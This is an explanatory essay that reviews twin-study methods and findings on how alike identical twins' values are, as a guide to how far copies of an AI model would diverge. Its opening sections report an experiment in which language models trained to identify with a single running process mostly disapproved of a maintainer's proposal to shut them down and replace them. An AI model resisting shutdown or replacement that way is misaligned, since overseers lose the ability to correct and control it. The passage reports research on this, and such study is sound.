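# Identical twins and clonal animals as evidence on how far copies of an AI would keep the same values

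## What do twin studies measure, and why apply them to copies of an AI?

Identical twins grow from one fertilised egg and so start with almost exactly the same DNA. Copies of an AI model start out exactly the same, because a model is a file of numbers that a computer can duplicate without error. Both twins and copies then go on to have different experiences. How long the copies keep the same values may affect whether anything is lost when someone shuts one of them down. Psychologists have studied twins since at least the 1930s, and their many measurements of how much people with the same genes differ are an obvious place to look for a first estimate of how far the copies' values would diverge.

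The answer depends partly on what the system takes itself to be. In *The Role of Self-Concept in Language Models*, Hao and Ho (2026) trained five open language models on short statements about what the word "I" refers to. Different versions learned to describe themselves as their weights, their model family, a goal, a set of preferences or a single running process. Hao and Ho then asked each version whether it approved of a maintainer's proposal to shut it down and hand its work to an identical system elsewhere. Versions that described themselves as something copyable approved 74% to 95% of the time, while those that described themselves as a single running process approved 11% of the time. Before this training, the models approved 47% of the time. These are stated choices about a hypothetical case.

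The most relevant versions here, those trained to equate themselves with their preferences, approved of their replacement 84% of the time when it was identical and 13% of the time when it was an unrelated model. Hao and Ho tested only those two extremes. A copy that began identical and then spent a year on different work would fall somewhere in between, depending on how much its values had changed. Twins provide indirect evidence about such copies.

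### How researchers divide up the differences between people

Twin research needs two kinds of twins. Identical (monozygotic) twins come from one egg that splits within two weeks of conception (Segal, 2017, *Twins Reared Together and Apart*). Fraternal (dizygotic) twins come from two eggs and share half their genes on average, like any siblings. Even identical twins are not perfect genetic copies. Steven Byrnes, in *Heritability*, cites an estimate that about 360 new mutations separate the average pair.

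Researchers measure some trait in many pairs and compute a correlation, r. It is 0 when one twin's score gives no help in guessing the other's, and 1 when the twins' scores match perfectly. They then divide the variance of the trait, a measure of how much people in the population differ, into three shares that add up to 1:

- a², the genetic share, also called heritability;
- c², the share from the shared environment, meaning non-genetic influences that make people raised in one family more alike;
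- e², the share from the nonshared environment, meaning whatever makes identical twins raised together differ.

Each share describes differences within one population at one time. Byrnes illustrates this by imagining that everyone on Earth had the same DNA. Eye colour would then vary much less, height somewhat less, and native language exactly as much as now, so their heritabilities are high, medium and zero respectively. The number of arms a person has depends on genes about as much as any trait can, yet its heritability is low because most of the few differences come from accidents. A high heritability therefore does not mean that a trait is fixed, and a recent twin study, *Genetic influences on diet in young Swedish adults*, cautions against treating such shares as causal effects.

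"Nonshared environment" is a misleading name for e² because e² includes chance events in the body's growth and measurement error, as well as differences in experience such as one twin happening to get a good job. *Genetic and Environmental Contributions to Facial Morphological Variation*, a study of twins' faces using 3D scans, put scanning error at 1% and landmark placement error at 5%, both of which are included in e².

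The formulas follow from what each kind of pair has in common. Identical twins raised together share their genes and their home. Identical twins reared apart share only their genes. So:

- r for identical twins raised together = a² + c²
- r for identical twins reared apart = a²
- e² = 1 − r for identical twins raised together

Separated twins are rare, so most studies instead compare identical twins with fraternal twins, whose correlation should be ½a² + c². Subtracting the fraternal correlation from the identical one and doubling the result gives a², the genetic share. In a worked example from *The Etiology of Science Performance*, correlations of 0.80 for identical twins and 0.50 for fraternal twins give a genetic share of 60%, leaving 20% for the shared environment and 20% for the nonshared environment.

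Estimating heritability from twins rests on assumptions that Barry, Walker and colleagues (2022) set out in *How to estimate heritability*. Parents must pair up at random with respect to the trait. Twins must resemble the rest of the population. Identical and fraternal pairs must have equally similar surroundings in the ways that affect the trait. The simple version of the method also requires that genetic effects add up, so no gene's effect depends on another gene or on the home. For twins reared apart, the two homes must be no more alike than any two homes picked at random, and the twins must not have influenced each other. Joseph (2022), in *A Reevaluation of the 1990 Minnesota Study of Twins Reared Apart*, disputes that the best-known separated pairs meet such conditions.

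The assumption of equal surroundings is the most criticized. *A Critical Assessment of the Equal-Environment Assumption of the Twin Method* pools data on childhood adversity and shows that identical twins share more of it than fraternal twins do. The correlation for being bullied was 0.67 in identical pairs and 0.39 in fraternal pairs, and for stressful or traumatic events it was 0.58 and 0.41. If such adversity shapes the trait being studied, the formulas count some of its effect as genetic. Byrnes replies that similar treatment breaks the assumption only when it happens because the twins are identical as such. If two children are both stubborn for genetic reasons and their parents are strict with both, the strictness is one way their genes affect them, so it belongs in a². Comparisons of families where the parents are wrong about which kind of twins they have also mostly support the assumption.

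Additivity looks shakier, at least for personality. Segal reports results from the Minnesota Study of Twins Reared Apart, which ran from 1979 to 1999. On a questionnaire with 11 personality scales, the median correlations were 0.51 for identical twins raised together and 0.49 for those raised apart, compared with 0.23 and 0.21 for fraternal twins. For the twins raised together, the formulas give an a² of 0.56 and a c² of −0.05, which is impossible for a share of variance. An error that small could be noise, but Byrnes has an explanation that would make it systematic. Where genes act in combination, identical twins share every combination, while fraternal twins share about half their genes and only about a quarter of the pairs of genes. Fraternal twins then resemble each other less than half as much as identical twins do, and the simple formula overestimates a². On that account, the a² in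 the formulas for identical twins is the whole genetic contribution, including combinations, which geneticists call broad-sense heritability.

Other mixtures would fit as well. *Quantifying and addressing parameter indeterminacy in the classical twin design* (2005) argues that, in general, different mixtures of genetic effects, family environment and non-random mating can produce the same twin correlations. *Twin heritability models can tell you whatever you want to hear*, a sharper critique, lists half a dozen more terms that the standard model sets to zero.

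Most of this dispute is about how much of twins' similarity comes from their genes and how much from their shared home. For AI copies, the question is how different they become, and twin studies give firmer evidence on that. Estimating e² requires only the correlation for identical twins raised together, with no data on fraternal twins. Unequal surroundings still matter, because if identical twins lead unusually similar lives, pairs raised together will understate how different two people with the same genes could become in less similar circumstances. Pairs reared apart are a better guide to that, since the differences between them reflect both c² and e².

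### From correlations to distances

Comparing the typical gap between two twins with the typical gap between two strangers from the same population is more useful than giving a correlation, because a correlation of 0.5 doesn't quite mean "half the same".

Suppose a trait is normally distributed with variance σ². If two people's scores correlate at r, the difference between them has variance 2σ²(1 − r). For strangers r is 0, so the variance is 2σ². The average size of a normally distributed difference is proportional to its standard deviation, the square root of the variance, so the average gap within pairs is √(1 − r) times the average gap between strangers. If identical twins' scores correlate at 0.5, the average gap between twins is √0.5, or about 71%, of the average gap between strangers.

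Because of the square root, distances shrink slowly as correlations rise. Twins need a correlation of 0.75 for the gap between them to be half the gap between strangers. The correlations Segal reports convert to distances as follows.

| Trait and type of pair | Correlation | Average gap, as a share of the gap between strangers |
|---|---|---|
| Height, identical, together | 0.93 | 26% |
| Height, identical, apart | 0.86 | 37% |
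| IQ, identical, apart | 0.73 | 52% |
| Personality, identical, together | 0.51 | 70% |
| Personality, identical, apart | 0.49 | 71% |
| Personality, fraternal, together | 0.23 | 88% |

On the IQ scale, which has a standard deviation of 15 points, two strangers differ by about 17 points on average and identical twins raised apart by about 9. Individual pairs vary widely around such averages. For a trait with a correlation of 0.5 between identical twins, about a quarter of pairs differ by more than the average gap between strangers.

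Measurement error and small samples affect every figure of this kind. Measurement error makes the gap look wider than it is. Suppose people's scores on a questionnaire correlate at only 0.8 when they retake it a few weeks later. A twin correlation of 0.5 on that questionnaire then implies about 0.63 for the underlying trait, and the gap falls from 71% to 61%. Small samples make the gap uncertain. *How to read a twin study*, a textbook chapter, treats 20 pairs of each type as too few, 100 as probably adequate and 200 or more as comfortable. The Minnesota study had 81 identical pairs reared apart and 56 fraternal ones. With 81 pairs, a measured correlation of 0.5 is compatible with a true correlation of about 0.3 to 0.65, and so with a gap of roughly 60% to over 80%.

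### Values, temperament and ability

Values are lasting priorities about what matters, such as honesty over loyalty or tradition over freedom. Height, IQ and personality are not values. Values also differ from temperament, which is a person's habitual style of feeling and reacting, such as how easily they get frightened, and from abilities, which are what someone can do. Finally, values differ from the means a person picks to serve them, since two people who care equally about the poor may vote for opposite parties.

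One pair of identical twins in the Minnesota study, Jack and Oskar, had similar personalities but opposing national loyalties. They were born in Trinidad in 1933 to a Jewish father and a Catholic mother, who separated when the boys were six months old. Jack stayed in Trinidad and grew up Jewish. Oskar went with his mother to Nazi Germany, where he grew up Catholic and took part in the Hitler Youth. Segal, who worked on the study for nine years, reports that the two men were similar in ability and personality and handled fear in the same way. Oskar worried that someone would discover his Jewish roots and became fiercely pro-German, while Jack worried about his German roots and became fiercely pro-British. Each later accepted that he would have held the views he loathed if they had swapped places.

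The two men may have had the same temperament but opposite values. But the story would also fit if they shared a priority, safety among their neighbours, and pursued it through whatever loyalty their surroundings rewarded. One anecdote cannot show which reading is right, and larger studies of twins' attitudes have the same ambiguity.

The distinction matters at least as much for AI. A copy working for a buyer and a copy working for a seller will push a price in opposite directions, even if neither's priorities have changed. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by more than 100 experts, similarly distinguishes capabilities from alignment. It defines capabilities as the tasks a system can perform and how competently it performs them, and alignment as the system's propensity to use its capabilities in line with human intentions, values or norms.

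### Where copies of an AI can be the same or differ

Copies of a language model can match or differ in their weights, their context and any further training. The *weights* are the numbers set by training that store what the model has learned. They stay fixed while the model answers questions, and copies made from the same file start with identical weights. The *context* is the text a copy is working from: its instructions, the conversation so far, and any notes or memories retrieved by the surrounding software. Copies with the same weights can have entirely different contexts within seconds of starting. *Further training* changes a copy's weights after the copy is made. Developers usually call this fine-tuning, or continual fine-tuning when they repeat it, with each round building on the last. Clearing the text and deleting stored memories removes a difference in context, but a difference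 from further training remains until someone restores the old weights or trains the copy again.

Copies can also differ by chance. A model usually picks its words partly at random, so the same weights reading the same text can give different answers on two occasions. Anyone who compares two copies on one answer each will mistake some of this randomness for a difference in values, much as a twin study counts measurement error in e². For their main comparisons, Hao and Ho drew 64 answers per scenario from each version and reported rates.

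The variance shares from twin studies do not carry over to copies. Heritability is the share of variation that comes from genetic differences, and exact copies have no differences in their weights, so their "heritability" would be zero for every trait and all their differences would count as e². The distance between twins is easier to apply to copies, but it needs a baseline. For twins the baseline is the distance between strangers, and for copies it would have to be something like the distance between unrelated models.

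Hao and Ho's experiment suggests how much further training can change copies of a model. They made five main versions of each model from the same starting weights, training each version on only 1,200 short dialogues. When asked to approve their own replacement by an identical system, the versions trained to equate themselves with a goal approved 95% of the time, compared with 11% for the versions trained to equate themselves with one running process.

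## How alike are the values of identical twins?

On personality questionnaires, identical twins differ about 70% as much as strangers do, whether they grew up together or apart. Researchers have less often asked twins about religion, politics and priorities in life, and the results vary more from study to study.

### Values in twins reared apart

Twins who grew up in different homes are the closest human counterpart to copies of an AI working in different places. Much of the evidence on their values comes from the Minnesota study. By 1990, its staff had given more than 100 sets of twins or triplets a week of psychological and physiological tests, according to *Sources of human psychological differences* (1990). In *Genetic and Environmental Influences on Special Mental Abilities*, Bouchard, Segal and Lykken (1990) report that, on average, 49 of the identical pairs parted at about four months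 and met again at age 30, while the 25 fraternal pairs parted at about 13 months and met again at age 37.

Many parents try hard to pass on their religion, so religious values are a good place to look for an effect of upbringing. *Genetic and Environmental Influences on Religious Interests, Attitudes, and Values* (Waller et al., 1990) reports results from 53 identical and 31 fraternal pairs reared apart, who completed five scales. The scales measured how much people value religion, how fundamentalist their beliefs are, and how much religious pastimes and occupations interest them. For two of the scales, the study also included 458 identical and 363 fraternal pairs reared together. Genetic differences accounted for about half the variance on all five scales. This implies that identical twins reared apart would correlate at about 0.5 on religiousness, much as they do on personality.

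The figure for political attitudes is similar. *Evidence for the construct validity and heritability of the Wilson–Patterson conservatism scale* (McGue, Bouchard and colleagues, 2003) estimated a heritability of 0.56 from a 28-item questionnaire on social attitudes, given to 54 identical and 46 fraternal twin pairs reared apart. That implies that the gap between identical twins is about 66% of the gap between strangers. Conservatism scores were largely unrelated to IQ and to ten of the study's eleven personality scales, the exception being traditionalism. So the twins' similar politics probably did not result from similar intelligence or temperament.

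These samples are small. If 54 pairs correlate at 0.56, the true correlation could easily be anywhere from about 0.35 to 0.7, which would make the gap anywhere from 55% to 80%. A larger study measured right-wing authoritarianism, a preference for a traditional society with strong authorities. *Authoritarianism revisited* (McCourt, Bouchard and colleagues, 1999) combined 77 pairs reared apart with 857 raised together. Genes accounted for about 50% of the variance and the nonshared environment for 35%. The remaining 15% could come from the shared environment or from people marrying others with similar views. Such marriages make fraternal twins more alike genetically than the standard formulas assume, so the extra resemblance is wrongly attributed to the shared environment.

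McCourt and colleagues also looked at descriptions of the homes in which people grew up. Features of the home that psychologists had linked to authoritarianism were associated with higher scores among people raised by biological relatives, but not among adoptees. We would expect this if parents' genes influenced both how they ran the home and how their children turned out, although a sample of this size could miss a modest effect of the home itself.

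*Sources of human psychological differences* reports that identical twins reared apart are about as similar in their social attitudes in general as those raised together. If that is right, growing up in the same house does little to make identical twins' values more alike.

### Were the twins really reared apart?

The psychologist Jay Joseph thinks "reared apart" is a misleading description of most of these pairs. In an article for Mad in America, a website critical of mainstream psychiatry, he reviewed the published case histories of 75 identical pairs from three studies done in the United States, Britain and Denmark between 1937 and 1965. Many of the twins had grown up with different branches of the same family, often in the same town. In one British pair, two aunts who lived next door to each other took one boy each, and the boys were "constantly in and out of each other's houses". Another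 pair spent their first five years apart and the next twelve together, at the same schools. Some pairs had much less contact. Gladys and Helen, an American pair, were separated at 18 months and did not meet again until they were 28.

Later studies in Sweden and Finland included no such histories and defined "reared apart" loosely. The Swedish team counted twins who were separated by the age of 11. The Finnish twins were separated at 4.3 years on average, and 12 of the 30 identical pairs had stayed together until they were between 6 and 10.

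Joseph also argues that volunteer samples favour similar pairs. Twins can volunteer together only if they know of each other, and some found each other because someone noticed how alike they were. Pairs who grew up to be very different people would be less likely to be noticed. Joseph says the Minnesota researchers have refused outsiders access to their raw data and case histories, and he assumes that their pairs were no more separate than those in the older studies.

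In the 2022 critique of the Minnesota IQ results, Joseph adds that the researchers largely overlooked cohort effects, which are similarities that come from being born at the same time. Even unrelated people of the same age and sex will share some attitudes. Adjusting scores for age and sex removes the simplest form of this resemblance, but not the resemblance that comes from growing up in similar towns with similar churches.

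Thomas Bouchard, who led the Minnesota study, replied to that critique in *The Garden of Forking Paths* (2023). He concedes that the study was not a true experiment and that its pairs were "a sample of convenience", but argues that twins don't have to be complete strangers to be informative. Some pairs had more contact than others, so researchers can check whether the pairs with more contact are also more alike.

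Identical twins raised apart do not seem to be more alike in IQ when they were less separated. Bouchard took the 39 pairs from older studies that one critic, Susan Farber, had classed as highly separated and found a correlation of 0.76, compared with 0.75 for all 82 pairs. Another critic, Howard Taylor, had reported that twins raised by relatives were more alike in IQ (0.75) than twins raised in unrelated families (0.56). When Bouchard repeated the comparison using the other IQ test the same twins had taken, the correlations were 0.66 for twins raised by relatives and 0.77 for twins raised in unrelated families. He concludes that the critics had kept dividing small samples until they found a pattern.

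Bouchard has the stronger argument about IQ, but values could easily be different. Twins who write to each other every week can persuade each other to join a church or leave a political party much more easily than they can raise each other's scores on a reasoning test. A check on IQ is therefore weak evidence that contact doesn't affect religiousness or conservatism. In the Minnesota study's favor, Joseph's case histories are not from Minnesota, and the average Minnesota pair was separated about four years younger than the average Finnish pair. But the average age at separation doesn't establish how much contact the twins had as children, and only the unpublished histories could.

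The comparison with twins raised together gives some further evidence that contact is not the main reason separated twins have similar values. If it were, twins who shared a bedroom for 18 years should be far more alike than twins who met a few times a year, but on social attitudes they apparently are not. This argument would fail if a little contact had nearly as much effect as growing up together, or if similar pairs had been much more likely to volunteer.

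The reared-apart studies deserve only moderate trust as estimates of the genetic share. They are more useful for judging how different identical twins can become, because most of the flaws Joseph lists would usually make the twins look more alike than a random pair with the same genes. These flaws include contact, similar homes and selective volunteering, though contact can also drive twins apart, and a few of the British pairs fought whenever they met. The correlations of 0.5 to 0.56 are therefore more likely to overstate than understate how similar separated twins' answers are. Measurement error has the opposite effect, making twins look less alike than they are.

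### Values in twins raised together

Most recent twin studies of values use a scheme by the psychologist Shalom Schwartz, which describes people's priorities rather than their opinions about particular policies. It has ten basic values: power, achievement, hedonism, stimulation, self-direction, universalism, benevolence, tradition, conformity and security. Schwartz arranged them in a circle, with compatible values next to each other and conflicting values opposite, so someone who cares a lot about power tends to care less about everyone's welfare. The circle's two main dimensions run from self-enhancement (power and achievement) to self-transcendence (benevolence and universalism), and from openness to change (stimulation and self-direction) to conservation (tradition, conformity and security).

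Children seem to have such priorities by age seven. Uzefovsky, Döring and Knafo-Noam (2015), in *Values in Middle Childhood*, studied 62 identical and 112 fraternal pairs of Israeli seven-year-olds. Each child looked at 20 cartoons of a character doing things such as helping others or being rich and powerful, and sorted them by how important they were in the child's own life. Only two cartoons could go in the top group, so the children had to choose between values. Different experimenters tested the two twins in each pair. The correlations between identical twins were 0.45 for self-enhancement, 0.37 for conservation, 0.31 for self-transcendence and 0.19 for openness to change.

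Kandler, Gottschling and Spinath (2016), in *Genetic and Environmental Parent–Child Transmission of Value Orientations*, found similar figures for German children aged 7 to 11. They sent questionnaires to the families of 138 identical and 261 fraternal pairs. Respondents rated how much they resembled the person described in each item, such as someone who likes to take risks. Correlations for identical twins ranged from 0.19 for security to 0.50 for benevolence and averaged 0.36 across eight values.

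The German team also gave the questionnaire to the twins' parents, which let them test whether parents pass on values by example and teaching or through their genes. The children's answers correlated only weakly with their parents', at 0.23 or less. Once the team accounted for shared genes, the parents' values explained on average about 1% of the differences between children.

Upbringing may still matter. Kandler and colleagues point out that parents may teach nearly all children to put kindness above power, which would shift everyone's answers without creating differences between families. One parent's values may also affect two siblings differently, which the model would count as nonshared environment. The Israeli data contain a more direct sign of family influence. On a scale from 1 to 5, children from religious families rated conservation at 3.35 and openness to change at 2.76, compared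 with 3.13 and 2.97 for children from other families. Uzefovsky and colleagues reason that seven-year-olds do not choose their family's religion, so the religion probably shapes the values. But inherited dispositions could explain some of the link if they make parents religious and children cautious.

Australian twins aged 18 to 33 answered a questionnaire on all ten values. For the 133 identical pairs, the correlation averaged about 0.30 across the values, from 0.10 for achievement to 0.52 for tradition.

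The best recent figures for older adults come from Norway. For *Attachment and Political Personality are Heritable and Distinct Systems* (2024), Kleppesto, Czajkowski and colleagues surveyed twins born between 1945 and 1960, including 708 complete pairs. They measured authoritarianism, altruism and social dominance orientation, which is a preference for some groups in society to rank above others. They measured altruism by asking about past acts, such as giving blood, so the results reflect behaviour more than priorities.

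The table compares the estimates from Israel (Uzefovsky and colleagues), Germany (Kandler and colleagues), Norway (Kleppesto and colleagues) and the United States (McCourt and colleagues, whose sample included the 77 pairs reared apart). The last column gives the average gap between identical twins raised together as a fraction of the average gap between strangers, which is the square root of the nonshared share of the variance.

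| Measure | Sample | Age | Genetic | Shared | Nonshared | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-enhancement | Israel, 174 pairs | 7 | 47% | 0% | 53% | 73% |
| Self-transcendence | Israel, 174 pairs | 7 | 29% | 0% | 71% | 84% |
| Conservation | Israel, 174 pairs | 7 | 31% | 0% | 69% | 83% |
| Openness to change | Israel, 174 pairs | 7 | 0% | 19% | 81% | 90% |
| Eight values, average | Germany, 399 pairs | 7–11 | 26% | 9% | 65% | 81% |
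| Two broad dimensions, average | Germany, 399 pairs | 7–11 | 44% | 0% | 56% | 75% |
| Ten values, average | Australia, 280 pairs | 18–33 | 23% | 6% | 71% | 84% |
| Authoritarianism | United States, 934 pairs | Adult | 50% | 15% | 35% | 59% |
| Authoritarianism | Norway, 708 pairs | 56–71 | 32% | 30% | 37% | 61% |
| Social dominance | Norway, 708 pairs | 56–71 | 30% | 2% | 68% | 82% |
| Altruistic acts | Norway, 708 pairs | 56–71 | 32% | 8% | 60% | 77% |

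On most of these measures, identical twins differ 73% to 90% as much as strangers do. They are less alike in their values, as measured by questionnaires, than in their personalities. Authoritarianism is the clear exception. The American and Norwegian estimates of the share of its variation due to nonshared environment are nearly the same, even though their estimates of the genetic share are far apart.

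Religious values may be another exception. Button and colleagues, cited by Uzefovsky and colleagues, attributed 41% of the variation among young adults to genes and 37% to shared environment. Identical twins would then correlate at about 0.78, and the gap between them would be less than half that between strangers. Waller and colleagues' data on identical twins raised apart imply a correlation of only about 0.5, so a common home may well keep twins closer on religion than their genes alone would. Twins raised together can share a religious community, whose set beliefs and weekly services are a strong influence.

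### Why the estimates differ so much

*Beyond culture and the family* (2020), a review by Twito and Knafo-Noam of all the published twin studies of values, reports heritability estimates from 24.5% to 85.7%. That range includes only the statistically significant estimates. In a small study an estimate has to be large to reach significance, so the range leaves out mostly low estimates. It would exclude the Australian estimates of 11% for power and 0% for achievement. A typical heritability is probably nearer the bottom of the range than the middle.

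Chance accounts for much of the spread in these estimates. For seven of the ten values in the Australian data, the 95% interval for the genetic share included zero. For universalism, that interval was 0% to 47%, while the interval for the share due to nonshared influences was narrower, at 53% to 79%.

The estimates also depend on which model researchers choose. When Uzefovsky and colleagues let all three influences vary, they estimated self-enhancement at 33% genetic, 11% shared and 56% nonshared. They then followed standard practice and dropped the shared part because it was too small to distinguish from zero. The genetic estimate rose to 47%, while the nonshared estimate fell only slightly, to 53%. A zero in the table's "shared" column therefore often means that the sample was too small to detect an effect of the home.

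On achievement, identical twins correlated at 0.47 in the German sample (adjusted for age and sex) and 0.10 in the Australian one. With over 130 identical pairs in each, chance alone would rarely produce such a gap. The samples differ in age, country and scoring. The German team subtracted each child's average rating from all of that child's answers, which removes the habit of agreeing with everything and leaves only how the child ranks one value against another. An adult who rates every value highly will seem to care about achievement on the Australian scoring but not on the German one.

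Identical twins are also more alike on broad values than on specific ones. In the German data, the nonshared share averaged 65% for single values but 56% for the two broad dimensions. Broad scores combine more answers, so errors on individual questions partly cancel out. The broad dimensions may also be closer to whatever genes affect. Kandler and colleagues suggest this when they describe general motives, such as getting along and getting ahead, as the inherited core of more specific values.

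Finally, the results depend on the population studied. Kleppesto and colleagues caution that their Norwegian sample was culturally homogeneous and had a narrow range of incomes and education. In a more diverse and unequal country, homes would differ more, so the shared environment could account for more of the variance.

### Correcting for unreliable questionnaires

Some of the measured gap between twins is error, since questionnaires pick up moods, misreadings and careless ticks along with people's values. The standard correction treats each person's score as a true value plus random error. The *reliability* of the questionnaire, ρ, is the share of the variance in scores that comes from true values. If one twin's errors have nothing to do with the other's, errors add to the differences between people but nothing to the resemblance within pairs, so:

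- measured correlation = ρ × true correlation
- true correlation = measured correlation ÷ ρ

In the German study, identical twins correlated at 0.45 on benevolence and 0.37 on self-direction, after adjusting for age and sex. The lower correlation for self-direction may reflect measurement error rather than less similarity in how much twins value independence, because the children's self-direction scale had a reliability of only 0.61, against 0.80 for benevolence.

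| | Benevolence | Self-direction |
|---|---|---|
| Measured correlation | 0.45 | 0.37 |
| Reliability | 0.80 | 0.61 |
| Corrected correlation | 0.45 ÷ 0.80 = 0.56 | 0.37 ÷ 0.61 = 0.61 |
| Gap before correction | 74% | 79% |
| Gap after correction | 66% | 63% |

The order reverses, and for self-direction the gap between identical twins shrinks from 79% to 63% of the gap between strangers. When Kandler and colleagues applied their own correction to all eight values, the average nonshared share of the variance fell from 65% to 50%, which would reduce the average gap from 81% to 71%.

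However, the correction is accurate only if the reliability figure is. These figures measure internal consistency, which is how well answers to different items on a scale agree on one occasion. A child in a rebellious mood may answer every item about independence in the same way. The scale then looks reliable even though the mood will pass, so the correction is too small. The correction is too large if twins make the same errors, which could easily happen when two eight-year-olds fill in a posted questionnaire at the same table. This is a good reason to test twins separately, as the Israeli team did.

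The correction can give implausible results when a scale's measured reliability is low. The Norwegian altruism scale had a reliability of only 0.42, and the genetic and shared-environment shares of the variance imply a correlation of about 0.40 between identical twins. Dividing 0.40 by 0.42 gives 0.95, which would make identical twins almost the same in altruism. More likely, internal consistency understates the reliability of the total score, because the scale asks about a few unrelated acts, such as giving blood and pushing a stranger's car out of the snow. People who have done one have often not done the other, so the items agree poorly even if everyone answers accurately.

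Eftedal, Kleppestø and colleagues (2022), in *Justice sensitivity is undergirded by separate heritable motivations*, used a more elaborate model to try to get round the problem. They drew on the same group of Norwegian twins, including 312 identical pairs, and asked how strongly people react to injustice as its victim, observer, beneficiary or perpetrator. Each role had only two questions, and identical twins' answers correlated at just 0.26 to 0.35. Eftedal and colleagues then looked for underlying traits that would explain the pattern of answers across all eight questions, which leaves out most of the error in any one of them.

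One twin study found two traits in how people respond to injustice. People high in principled sensitivity react more strongly to injustice whoever suffers from it. People high in opportunistic sensitivity react strongly when they are the victims and weakly when they are the culprits. Genes accounted for 45% of the variance in the principled trait and 69% in the opportunistic one, with no sign of an effect from shared environment. The gap between identical twins would then be 74% of the gap between strangers for the principled trait and 56% for the opportunistic one, compared with 81% to 86% on the raw scores. Neither trait correlated with any of the five main personality dimensions at more than 0.17, so they are not just aspects of temperament.

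The results still depend on the choice of model. In a version that fitted the data almost as well, the opportunistic trait was entirely genetic, so identical twins would not differ in it at all. Corrections of this kind show that raw questionnaire scores overstate how much identical twins' values differ, but they don't give a precise figure for the true difference. For most values, a reasonable estimate is that identical twins differ 60% to 75% as much as strangers do.

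Strangers from the same society agree on a lot, though. On the six-point scale in the German study, two unrelated children differed by about 0.8 points on average in how much they valued benevolence relative to their other values, and identical twins by about 0.5. The average child rated benevolence 2.4 points above power. So although identical twins differ more than half as much as strangers do, they will still nearly always agree that helping people matters more than having power over them.

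## What makes identical twins differ?

Identical twins who grow up together have the same genes and parents, yet on most questionnaires about values they differ well over half as much as strangers do. Behavioural geneticists attribute these differences to the nonshared environment, e², which is only a name for whatever variation remains after they subtract the effects of genes and a shared home.

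John Loehlin and Robert Nichols drew attention to this remainder in a 1976 book on 850 pairs of twins. At least half the variance in personality seemed to be environmental, but the environment seemed to act "almost randomly" with respect to everything psychologists thought important. The behavioural geneticist Robert Plomin and his colleague David Rowe named the remainder "nonshared environment" in 1981. In *Nonshared environment*, Plomin (2024) explains that "environment" is just the field's traditional word for anything nongenetic.

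The remainder can contain:

- different events, such as an illness that only one twin catches, or different friends and teachers;
- different responses to the same event, such as a divorce that upsets one twin and relieves the other;
- developmental noise, which is random variation in how a body or brain forms;
- mutations that arise after the egg splits, and other molecular differences that build up over a lifetime;
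- measurement error.

A divorce that both twins live through can still count as "nonshared" because the word has two meanings, which the psychologist Eric Turkheimer separates in *Three Laws of Behavior Genetics and What They Mean* (2000). An event can be nonshared because only one twin lived through it, or because it made the twins less alike. Twin studies detect only the effects, so the divorce adds to e² if it makes the twins less alike, while a teacher whom only one of them had adds nothing if the teacher made no difference.

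Measurement error can't explain all the differences between identical twins. After correcting for it, about half the variance in the German children's values was still not explained by genes or shared environment.

### Mutations and other biological differences

After the egg splits, each twin's cells copy their DNA separately and make occasional mistakes, called somatic mutations. Estimates of how many separate a pair range from the average of five early ones that Plomin cites to the 360 that Byrnes cites. Early mutations matter most because a mistake in an embryo of a few cells passes to a large part of the body. Even 360 is very few compared with the three billion base pairs of human DNA, and most mutations have no noticeable effect.

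Some evidence suggests that somatic mutations affect behaviour. Researchers who examined the brains of autistic people after death found extra mutations in DNA that regulates genes in nerve cells. When only one of two identical twins has a psychiatric disorder, researchers have had less success finding extra mutations in the affected twin, but they mostly used blood, which can miss mutations in the brain. None of this work concerns values, and a handful of mutations seems unlikely to explain much of the ordinary difference between twins' priorities.

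Twins differ far more in methylation, the chemical tags on DNA that help to control how active each gene is. Across hundreds of thousands of sites, the average correlation between identical twins is only 0.14, which makes the typical gap between them 93% of the gap between strangers. But experiences can change methylation, so a difference in the tags may be a result of the twins' different lives rather than a cause. Cause and effect are easier to tell apart with mutations, because a person's behaviour doesn't determine which errors their cells make.

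The wiring of the brain is probably a more important source of difference. The neuroscientist Gerald Edelman predicted in 1987 that even identical twins would have neural connections that differ in ways that affect how their brains work. The best evidence that such random variation affects behaviour comes from genetically identical animals raised in nearly identical conditions, which a later section discusses.

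### The search for causes

Plomin and Denise Daniels began the search for specific causes in 1987, with a review published alongside 32 commentaries. None of the commentators denied that children from the same family are very different, but they disagreed about why. Plomin and Daniels proposed that anyone who suspects a cause, such as parenting, should show that parents treat siblings differently, that this treatment is linked to differences in how the children turn out, and that the link survives after allowing for genes. Ordinary siblings have different genes, and parents may be reacting to the effects of those differences. Identical twins remove this problem. If the twin who was treated more harshly also tends to be the more aggressive one, genes can't be the reason, though the aggression may have provoked the treatment.

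They also mentioned the "gloomy prospect" that the influences that matter might be "unsystematic, idiosyncratic, or serendipitous events", but set it aside because it would probably be a dead end for research.

Turkheimer and Waldron (2000), in *Nonshared environment*, reviewed 43 papers that compared siblings' environments with their adjustment, personality and ability. Birth order and age gaps explained 1% of the variance in the differences between siblings, differences in peers or teachers explained 5%, and all the measured factors together explained 13%. Studies that controlled for genes gave estimates about half as large. Expressing the result as a share of the variance in the whole population at least halves it again, leaving about 3%. Turkheimer gives the median as less than 2%, compared with about 50% for the nonshared environment as a whole, and concludes that "the gloomy prospect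 is true".

Most of those papers looked at a few influences at a time, so they could have missed the combined effect of many. Gidziela, Malanchini and colleagues (2023) tried to measure that combined effect in *Explaining the influence of non-shared environment (NSE) on symptoms of behaviour problems*, which used data on up to 4,039 pairs of twins born in England and Wales between 1994 and 1996. They took parents' answers to hundreds of questions about each twin, covering early adversity, discipline, the parents' feelings towards the child and the classroom. For each stage of childhood, they statistically combined the most useful answers into one score and used it to predict hyperactivity, conduct problems, emotional problems and trouble with peers at the next stage. To predict hyperactivity and conduct problems at age 21, they also combined the scores from every earlier stage.

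The table gives their results. "Through nonshared environment" means that the twin with the worse surroundings later had more problems than genes and a shared home would predict. "Through genes" means that the same genetic differences contributed to both the surroundings and the problems, as when a restless child provokes stricter discipline and stays restless.

| Prediction | Who rated the problems | Share of nonshared variance explained | Share of total variance explained through nonshared environment | Share of total variance explained through genes |
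|---|---|---|---|---|
| Next stage, average | Parents | 3.4% | 1.0% | 13.7% |
| Next stage, average | Teachers | 0.5% | 0.2% | 5.3% |
| Next stage, average | Twins | 0.9% | 0.5% | 4.9% |
| Age 21, all earlier scores | Parents | 4.7% | 2.0% | 11.0% |
| Age 21, all earlier scores | Twins | 0.3% | 0.2% | 5.0% |

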